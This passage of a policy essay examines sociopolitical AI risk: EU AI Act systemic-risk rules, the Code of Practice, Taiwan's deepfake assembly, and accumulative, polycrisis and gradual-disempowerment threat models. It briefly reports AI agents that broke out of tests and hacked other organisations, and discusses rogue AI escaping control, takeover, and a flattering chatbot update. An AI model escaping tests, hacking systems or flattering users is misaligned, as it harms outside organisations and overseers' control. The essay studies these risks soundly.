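or 0.25% of cases, so the comparison exposes 95% of the first model's errors. The official has to review 9.5% of all cases, which is 95,000 out of a million. If the models had similar training and share half their errors, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases and the comparison exposes only half of the first model's errors. Two suppliers are therefore worth much more if their models are really different. They also make it easier for a government to leave a supplier whose terms it rejects, though the cost may be too high for a small public body.

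Simulations could test an institution before it fails, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a fall in house prices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest having language models play members of the public. Researchers could then study how the range of opinions changes when most people use the same model, or how much harder a false belief is to correct after months of flattering replies.

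Simulation is most trustworthy for queues, where the outcome depends mainly on how many submissions arrive and how long each takes. We should trust it least for public opinion, because the simulated citizens come from the same kind of model whose influence the researchers want to measure. The March draft acknowledges that simulations inherit biases from their models and says researchers must check the results against real data.

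The draft also proposes "institutional safety levels", modelled on companies' frameworks. If a court moved from using AI for internal research memos to using it for recommendations on bail, it would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human approve each decision, and allow appeals. This is a sensible way to stop a public body from drifting into a risky use. But a level based on what the court's own AI can do would not respond to a surge of claims from outside. The court would also need a trigger based on its caseload, as Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed for lending.

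### Taiwan's citizens' assembly on deepfake advertisements

In 2024 Taiwan had a problem with deepfake advertisements that impersonated public figures on social media. According to the March draft, the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted platforms to be liable for unsolicited deepfakes, labels on unsigned advertisements, and slower service for platforms that refused to comply. They did not ask officials to judge whether individual posts were true. A law followed with support from several parties.

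The draft reports that impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year, but it does not give the number of advertisements at the start or end of that period or explain how anyone identified them. One of its two references is from 2024, probably too early to measure the full effect, so the figure presumably comes from the other, a 2025 Reuters investigation. Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the draft, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met, which is another reason to want independent figures.

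Even if the number is right, it doesn't show how much the assembly contributed. Parliament might have passed a similar law without it, platforms might have acted under other pressure, and advertisers might have moved to countries with weaker rules. A comparison with similar countries over the same period would help separate these explanations.

The process is better evidence than the percentage, because ordinary citizens considered a new AI problem, quickly reached a proposal and saw parliament act on it. However, the problem was unusually easy to agree on, since few people want to defend fraudulent advertisements. An assembly on how much surveillance the police may use would be a harder test.

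### Will societies adapt unaided?

Some people doubt that any of this planning is necessary. They argue that complex societies adjust better through many separate decisions than through central design, a view that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues associate with the economist Friedrich Hayek. People learn which sources to trust, companies sell better filters, and offices change their procedures. Planners may also misjudge the problem and impose rules that outlast it. Societies did eventually adapt to the printing press and the internet.

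Schmitz and colleagues found only moderate strain on public services, which is recent evidence for this view. Public bodies also learned to answer rumours faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some agencies published accurate, deliberately funny replies within minutes of spotting a hoax.

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* replied that AI gives institutions only years to adjust, whereas earlier technologies gave them decades. The March draft adds the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI may weaken the political and organisational capacity societies need to correct their mistakes. This weakening would be a serious problem if the damage were already severe, but moderate strain does not show that institutions have lost the ability to respond.

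The historical examples also give little reason to do nothing. The draft notes that institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet partly by creating new procedures and forms of oversight, which people had to design and argue for. An institution can also adapt in a way that leaves the public worse off. For example, an office might start charging for appeals, and its figures would then no longer include the people who cannot pay.

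## Which of these risks the law covers

When too many honest claims overload a court, no claimant has broken a rule, so nobody is responsible for preventing the harm unless a law gives them that duty. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but it defines that term much more narrowly than most researchers do and leaves out most of the problems on Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' list.

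### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

The definition, in Article 3 of the Act, has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the models.

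Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives negative effects on democratic processes as an example. Judges use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them, so damage to democracy counts only if it also meets the definition.

The Act ties systemic risk to advanced models because, according to Recital 111, such risks result from particularly high capabilities. People may not discover everything a model can do until after its release, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, and may consider how many users they have.

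Lawmakers added these rules late. Carey (2025) notes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the Commission proposed the Act, when there was little agreement about what harm such models might do. A compute threshold at least gave lawmakers a measure that companies could calculate before releasing a model.

The legal definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. This limit makes sense for biological weapons, where the danger begins when a model can do something no earlier model could. It works badly when the danger comes from the number of users. In 2020, GPT-3 could already write letters that state legislators answered almost as often as letters written by people. Many cheaper models can now do the same, so this ability is not specific to the most advanced models. A risk can therefore drop out of the legal definition as it becomes more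 common.

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) make a similar objection about large-scale discrimination and false statements by AI in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Drawing partly on research into finance, they would judge AI risks by the scale of the damage, whether it could be irreversible, how far it could spread through connected systems, and whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms. An individualist would reject the last criterion but could accept the other three.

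Another gap comes from the Act's distinction between models and systems. The systemic-risk duties apply to a model, but the harm to people usually comes from a system built on the model, such as a chatbot. Carey argues that such a system can go without serious oversight unless it belongs to one of the Act's predefined high-risk categories.

### How the Code of Practice narrows the duty

The Act requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't explain in detail how. Independent experts appointed by the Commission therefore drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance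 in another way.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* begins broadly. Appendix 1.1 lists five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and its examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power. Appendix 1.4 then names four risks that companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
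- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Democratic processes appear in this shorter list only as something that manipulation could undermine.

For each of the four risks that the Code names, a company must define measurable levels of capability in advance. Other risks are covered only if the company itself identifies them as systemic, after listing possible risks based on Appendix 1.1 and analysing each one. If it concludes that a risk to democracy is systemic, it may not release the model until that risk is acceptable. But it can also dismiss the risk by finding that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, which both the Act and the Code require of a systemic risk.

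The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A network of AI personas would fit this description, but belief homogenisation would not, because a chatbot that gives thousands of residents the same argument isn't targeting anyone. A flattering chatbot is a harder case. A company that made its chatbot flattering by accident could argue that any distortion wasn't strategic.

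The European Partnership for Democracy, a campaign network, criticised the Code in *Democracy and Electoral Processes* in September 2025. The paper calls the Code's treatment of democracy too vague and asks for a separate category of risks to civic discourse and elections, covering voter suppression, disinformation, forged election data, the marginalisation of some voices and the opaque use of AI by public bodies. The network overlooks the reference to democratic processes in Appendix 1.1, but it is right that companies do not always have to assess risks to them. Its list also omits the risk of a flood of honest submissions.

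The drafters kept the list short for two reasons. First, the Code refers to the international approaches described in recital 110, which address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This explains only part of the choice, since the recital also mentions bias and disinformation that threatens democratic values. The second reason is the Act's definition of these risks. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs of the drafting groups said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, because the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

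That is a fair defence of the drafters, since a voluntary code cannot widen a legal definition, but it does little to justify the definition itself. A separate category for elections would at least make companies look for the harm before dismissing it.

### Official decisions and elections

The Act deals better with official decisions than with public debate. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk regardless of the model's size, including some that control access to essential public services. These systems must keep records and allow human oversight, which addresses part of the problem of unauditable authority. A new version of the Dutch childcare model would probably be classed as high-risk.

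Many public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. This duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The assessment resembles the impact assessment Smuha proposed, but it focuses on people the system may affect rather than on everyone's interest in the rule of law.

Elections are less well protected. The European Partnership for Democracy points out that the Act treats a system that influences voters as high-risk only if someone intends it for that purpose, which is hard to prove for a tool with many uses. The Act also bans some kinds of manipulation, but only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A general chatbot with an accidental political slant would probably fall under neither rule.

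### Platforms, states and voluntary standards

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is binding and requires these companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services every year. One of its four categories of systemic risk covers effects on civic discourse, elections and public security, even when the content is legal and the technology is not advanced. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, and for sociopolitical risk they are clearly right. Its weakness is that it covers only very large services, and a chatbot counts as one only if the Commission designates it.

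The Council of Europe, a separate organisation from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024. It requires states to protect their democratic institutions and processes, including people's ability to take part in public debate and form opinions freely. Of these instruments, it comes closest to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' definition because it protects both public opinion and institutions. It binds only states that ratify it, and it enters into force only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. It also gives states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies.

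In the United States, the standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It distinguishes between harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, and divides harm to people into harm to individuals, groups and society. Its example of societal harm is damage to democratic participation or access to education. An organisation that uses the framework should therefore consider harm to groups and society as well as to individuals.

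### A flood of lawful comments

Suppose a ministry in an EU country invites comments on a new heating regulation. With a chatbot's help, 60,000 real people each send one honest comment. The staff can read 600 a day, so they need 100 working days, but the minister has to decide within 40.

| Instrument | Who might have a duty | Trigger | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules (binding) | Providers of the most advanced models | A risk specific to those models' capabilities | Hand over information, give access to the model, reduce the risk, withdraw the model, pay a fine |
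| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Providers that signed | The provider's own finding that the flood is a systemic risk | None under the Code itself |
| AI Act, transparency rules (binding) | Chatbot providers | Production of AI-generated text | Mark the text, pay a fine |
| Digital Services Act (binding) | Very large platforms and search engines | A foreseeable effect of their service on civic discourse | Change the service, pay a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
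| Council of Europe convention (binding on states that ratify it, once in force) | The state | A threat to democratic processes | None from a court of its own; states report to one another |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Nobody | An organisation's decision to use it | None |

The systemic-risk rules probably wouldn't apply, because cheaper models can write comments too. Even if the rules did apply, it is hard to think of a sensible order a regulator could issue. Withdrawing a chatbot because people used it to write to their government would do more damage than the delay the comments cause.

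Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry marks that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the marks (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). If the marks survived copying and editing, the ministry could estimate how many of the 60,000 comments involved AI, but it would still have to read them all.

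People who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that they used AI. This duty wouldn't cover the residents either, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use and because their comments are meant to inform the ministry, not the public.

The Digital Services Act would matter only if the campaign had spread on a large platform, because the ministry's website is far too small to count as a very large one. A large platform would have to consider the campaign's effect on civic discourse, but it would have no good reason to suppress a lawful campaign in which real people gave their own opinions.

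The convention puts the duty on the state, which could hire more readers, extend the deadline or convene a citizens' panel. But it sets no limit on how long a ministry may take to read its post, so a resident would struggle to enforce the duty.

If one company had instead invented the 60,000 people, laws against fraud and impersonation could apply, as they did to the fake FCC comments.

### Using existing law better

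*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), similarly finds that EU rules concentrate on technical faults, illegal content and harm to individuals, and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI. Like Smuha, the agency thinks these gradual effects are hard to trace to one company. It is mainly concerned with markets and trade, and its examples are systems that rank, recommend and nudge, but its reasoning applies equally well to the comments.

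The finding is slightly overstated for the Digital Services Act, which already covers lawful effects on civic discourse. This exception supports the agency's advice to use existing laws better rather than write new ones. The agency wants the EU to recognise collective risks, give supervisors better access to data, improve risk assessment tools and enforce the rules more strictly.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, could start by using the Code. Companies that signed it must take account of relevant information from the office when they list possible risks. The office could send them evidence about overloaded courts and ask whether their usage data show a surge coming. The Code already suggests privacy-preserving analysis of how people use a model. Companies could still reply that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, and only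 a change to the Act would remove that excuse.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify and delay it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

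The Commission has had full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

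In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. By 6 December it had only requested information. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Staffing may limit how much else it can do. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), although the Code's chairs had called for a safety unit of 100. Gao reports that member states are also behind, with only eight of the 27 having told the Commission their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. While the evaluators are busy with escaped agents, they are unlikely to prioritize problems such as slow courts and crowded consultations.

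## Where sociopolitical risk ends and existential risk begins

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues separate sociopolitical from existential risk on three grounds. Sociopolitical risks do not require anyone to lose control of an AI system or AI to automate all human labour, and they can arise with the AI that people already use.

Loss of control differs in kind from sociopolitical risk, because the harm comes from an AI system's own goals and not from how people use it. Automation is a matter of degree. A government could replace a tenth of its officials with AI or all of them, and there is no particular percentage at which sociopolitical risk becomes existential. Whether a risk comes from present-day AI is a matter of time, since a harm that begins with current models may grow with later ones.

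Permanence is what makes a catastrophe existential, but the three grounds describe only how damage begins. Damage that begins with congested courts could end with people permanently unable to govern themselves. The March draft partly supports this, since it counts gradual disempowerment as an existential risk and presents its own analysis as identifying the institutional mechanisms through which it happens. To that extent, sociopolitical risk is the early stage of an existential risk.

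### Decisive and accumulative risk

Researchers usually distinguish social from existential risks by how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. In 2023, for example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics, were different from his and not as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks this distinction neglects how one kind of risk can lead to the other.

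Kasirzadeh calls the familiar kind of existential risk decisive, because a single abrupt event settles humanity's fate. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up everything people need to live. Accumulative risk comes from many disruptions, none existential on its own, that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

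Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake recordings have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People resist efforts to restore order because they have learned to distrust everything they hear, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars, though no AI system in this story could have ended civilisation by itself.

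Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a poor reason to think it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, and the same connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines.

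### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more detailed account of how harms could add up. The model makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several different harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and greater inequality.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to amount to one.

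Bales assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI system has a limitless goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the usual assumptions about superintelligence.

The second claim rests mainly on the idea that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Inequality can turn people against an elite they see no way of joining, and the resulting unrest weakens the state. Emergencies use up money and staff. The WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service, for example, cost £92 million. Rich people have less reason to act if they can go to a private hospital when the public one shuts down. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

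An invented example shows how quickly unresolved crises could overwhelm a government. The government can resolve ten serious crises a year, and each one it fails to resolve lowers its capacity for the following year by one. It can handle ten new crises a year indefinitely, but if there are eleven, one is left over after the first year. In the second year it faces twelve and can resolve nine, in the third it faces fourteen and can resolve six, and by the fourth it can resolve none.

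Bales describes three ways such a breakdown could become existential. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and keep it. People could hand over most important decisions to AI systems because anyone who didn't would fall behind. Or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have prevented.

Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a space mission might fail without predicting that it will. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. Bales mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation and so reduce other harms, but doesn't weigh such effects against the harmful ones, so the paper doesn't indicate how likely a polycrisis is.

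Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes feedback that makes problems worse but none that slows them down, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the invented example, a government that adds enough staff each year to resolve two more crises clears its backlog in the third year. If it adds enough for only one more, it still fails, but a year later than before. Whether harms accumulate into a catastrophe can therefore depend on how strongly people respond, which we can't learn in advance from any of these scenarios.

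### Gradual disempowerment

Nothing has to collapse in the account that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Companies, governments and cultural life keep working, and may even work better, but people lose their influence over them. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
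2. People keep them that way through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and also because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for instance, and then use the law to become wealthier.
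6. If people lose enough influence over all of them, they can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not be able to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people might live comfortably on a public income while AI systems make most economic decisions. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues regard even permanent comfort without influence as an enormous loss of human potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts the loss of meaningful human agency as an existential event unless that agency is restored. Someone who cares mainly about survival and welfare could reasonably disagree.

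Solving one problem can create another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks, so whether AI systems are aligned does not distinguish sociopolitical risk from existential risk. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make almost the same argument about courts and public debate.

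Jedlička also thinks Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance, since people who see their influence shrinking may organise to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer in that competition removes those who resist. A firm that insists on human managers may lose its customers to one that doesn't. But this pressure is weaker where one law binds everyone. A country that required human judges in all its courts would not lose cases to a rival court system. The pressure is stronger between armies, because no government can bind its enemies by law.

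### Power concentration and oil-funded states

Sociopolitical and existential risk are hardest to separate in the case of power concentration, the seventh failure mode in the March draft. Both groups argue, drawing partly on the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly, that rulers give people rights because they need people's cooperation. A state that needs taxes, workers and soldiers has to bargain with the people who supply them.

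A government with an annual budget of €100 billion might get €80 billion of it from ordinary citizens' taxes. If a quarter of those citizens refuse to pay, the government loses €20 billion and has to negotiate. If AI companies instead supply the €80 billion and citizens only €20 billion, the same protest costs the government €5 billion, which it may be able to ignore. Citizens have then lost bargaining power to the companies.

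Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could make their refusal matter less. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, AI is new because it could weaken citizens' economic, ideological, military and political power at the same time. When rich people captured a government in the past, the threat of mass unrest could still force concessions.

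The closest real-world test is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens' taxes less. Andersen and Ross note that many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies. But comparisons between countries can mislead, because oil-rich autocracies may share some other feature that explains their politics, or a dictatorship may depend on oil because it has ruined its other industries.

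*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) tried to avoid these problems by following each country over time, with data from 1800 to 2006. It found no evidence that natural resources make countries more authoritarian. This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't settle the matter, because in many countries foreign companies kept much of the oil profit until governments nationalised the industry around the 1970s. Oil money can't free a ruler from depending on taxpayers if he never receives it. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), still found "robust evidence" that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

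Even on Ross's reading, the evidence better explains why autocracies survive than why democracies fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The analogy therefore gives more reason to worry about AI in existing dictatorships than about AI turning a stable democracy into a dictatorship.

The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger, because a ruler with oil revenue can do without taxes but still needs workers and soldiers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue, yet he fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army declared itself neutral. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have faced either problem. No such state has existed, so we can test only part of the argument against the history of oil states.

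### A table of harm and severity

A risk from AI is sociopolitical if it threatens society or its political institutions, and existential if humanity could not recover from the damage, so the same risk can be both.

| What AI harms | Recoverable | Permanent, but limited in scope | Permanent for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | A fraud loss that a bank refunds | A patient's death after a cyberattack on a hospital | Human extinction |
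| Institutions | A temporary loss of trust in official phone calls | An AI-supported autocracy that one country can never remove | A worldwide AI-supported autocracy that nobody can ever remove |

Sociopolitical risk covers the whole row for institutions, and existential risk covers the last column. They overlap where the two meet, in the worldwide autocracy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, alongside extinction. The middle column is for harm that is permanent but not existential, such as the death of a patient, or one country losing its freedom for good while the rest of the world keeps its own.

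The boundary between recoverable and permanent is less clear than the table suggests. If a regime has the same chance of falling every year, its average lifetime is

average lifetime in years = 1 / yearly chance of falling

A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average. If AI surveillance cuts the chance to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000 years. Neither regime is strictly permanent, and no sharp line between them separates a political disaster from an existential one. People living under a regime could not observe which kind of disaster it was, because they would have to predict how long it would last.

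The March draft's modest claim that sociopolitical and existential risks are related but "analytically distinguishable" still holds, although a single case can involve both.

### Whether weak institutions make extinction more likely

Sociopolitical damage could also increase existential risk without being existential itself. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a society whose institutions no longer work cannot coordinate against more advanced AI risks. Such coordination requires someone to decide what counts as a safe model and hold developers to that standard. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a more specific mechanism, in which polarised voters elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and parliament then struggles to pass any important law, including one on existential risks.

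Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company builds a catastrophically dangerous system, and regulators would stop nine in ten such systems before release. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If regulators would stop only six in ten because of congestion and distrust, the chance rises to 0.4%, even though the technology is no more dangerous.

These numbers are invented, and the true size of the effect is unknown. Its direction is plausible but not certain, since a more capable state is not always safer. The 2022 paper also warns that arms races between states divert attention and resources from existential risks, and an efficient government is better equipped to compete in one. The kind of state capacity that helps is the ability to inspect and restrain AI developers, including the government's own.

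### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the UK. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how serious those outcomes would be.

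Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risks also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Across the groups in the third experiment, people considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than existential ones.

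In the second experiment, however, existential headlines lowered the perceived seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of comparisons. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had more participants.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of alarming news, and "immediate" harms are not the same as sociopolitical ones. A person can also rate both concerns highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on public agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an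 open question.

Institutions' priorities are also hard to interpret. The EU's Code of Practice includes loss of control in its list of compulsory risks, but not damage to democracy. This may largely reflect the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, though it looks as if concern about existential risk has crowded out concern about sociopolitical risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the claim that talk of extinction increased investment in AI, since ChatGPT may have caused both.

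The remedies can conflict even when both concerns get enough attention and regulators have enough money. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for decisive risks, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, but for accumulative risks she recommends many separate bodies that monitor their own sectors and share what they find. Restricting the most capable models to a few licensed companies might make an AI takeover less likely, but, like limits on open-weight models, it would deepen governments' dependence on those companies.

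## How AI risk taxonomies draw their categories

Before a government can choose between central control and many separate monitors, it needs a list of the risks. Dozens of taxonomies list AI risks and sort them into categories, but their categories often differ because they use different criteria.

The scam call to Deborah Del Mastro can be classified by each method. By cause, it was a person's misuse of a tool; by intent, it was deliberate; by who suffered, it was a harm to an individual; and by severity, it was a loss of $5,400. A taxonomy could also sort harms by where someone might have intervened, which would put the call among the failures of voice-cloning or money-transfer services. A prosecutor needs to know the intent, an insurer the severity, and a regulator where a rule would help.

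Damage to institutions is harder to classify. Some taxonomies give it its own category, others divide it among several, and a few omit it.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed the idea of structural risk because the usual categories of misuse and accidents focus on the last step before the harm. Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes people's incentives.

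The essay uses the outbreak of the First World War as an illustration. European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as planned. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The essay's main AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a state that feared losing its own might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

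Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest identifying a structural risk by imagining a change in one person's behaviour. If a drunk driver stays at home, the danger from him disappears, whereas a structural risk remains about the same when one person acts differently. For example, the ministry that receives 60,000 honest comments can read only 24,000 before its deadline. If one resident doesn't write, 59,999 comments still arrive. About 36,000 people would have to stay silent before the staff could read everything in time.

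In their essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe present institutions mainly as a remedy. Legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives that lead companies to take risks, and they think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and skill. They don't discuss what happens if AI weakens these institutions, which is the main concern of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also sorts risks by cause. It lists four: malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, accidents caused by careless organisations, and rogue AI systems that escape control. Harm to institutions appears under more than one of these. A small group using AI to seize power falls under malicious use, while a society that hands its decisions to machines because of competition falls under the AI race. An overloaded court has no obvious place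 in the list, which covers only catastrophes.

### Societal-scale risk and responsibility

Critch and Russell wanted a taxonomy that would cover every societal-scale risk and place each one in a single category, so they sorted risks by who is responsible. If no single group is mainly responsible for the AI that causes the harm, the category is diffusion of responsibility. If one group is, the category depends on what its members expected and wanted. One category covers effects that were bigger than the group expected, and another covers effects that were worse. A third, wilful indifference, covers harmful side effects that the group knew about and accepted. The last two categories cover criminals and states that use AI as a weapon.

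Sorting harms by what the people responsible knew and expected avoids much of the overlap in other lists, but it requires knowing what they were thinking. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o would count as "worse than expected" if the company believed it would help users. If the company knew about the flattery and kept the update because people liked it, the update would count as "wilful indifference", even though the chatbot's answers would be the same.

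"Societal-scale" describes the size of a harm, so the term covers human extinction as well as widespread damage to democracy. Smuha's "societal harm" describes the kind of interest that AI damages. A biased police system in one small city can cause societal harm in her sense because it undermines equal treatment, even though it is not a societal-scale risk.

### Lists of harms

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a taxonomy in 2021 to help developers anticipate the harms of language models. It has six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from interacting with a chatbot, and economic and environmental harms. None is specifically about institutions, though misinformation comes closest because it includes a wider loss of trust in shared sources.

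In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues added a three-layer scheme for testing AI. For a chatbot that advises residents about a hospital closure, researchers would test at the capability layer whether it gives correct travel times. At the human-interaction layer, they would test whether residents believe it when it is wrong. At the systemic-impact layer, they would examine whether the health authority can still find out what residents think. Most existing tests covered only capability. The scheme sorts problems by where researchers should look for them. With it, Weidinger and colleagues anticipated the position paper's argument, made three years later, that tests of individual outputs miss aggregate effects.

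Renee Shelby and colleagues reviewed computing research to help people who build algorithmic systems recognise harms early. Their 2023 taxonomy has five kinds:

- representational harm, such as a demeaning stereotype
- allocative harm, such as the loss of a job or benefit
- quality-of-service harm, when a system works worse for some groups
- interpersonal harm, such as harassment or surveillance by a partner
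- social system harm, which includes damage to politics, culture, the economy and the environment

Under this taxonomy, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal caused allocative harm to parents and social system harm to the rule of law. The taxonomy therefore already separates harm to people from harm to institutions. But its social system category is much broader than sociopolitical risk, since it also includes pollution from data centres.

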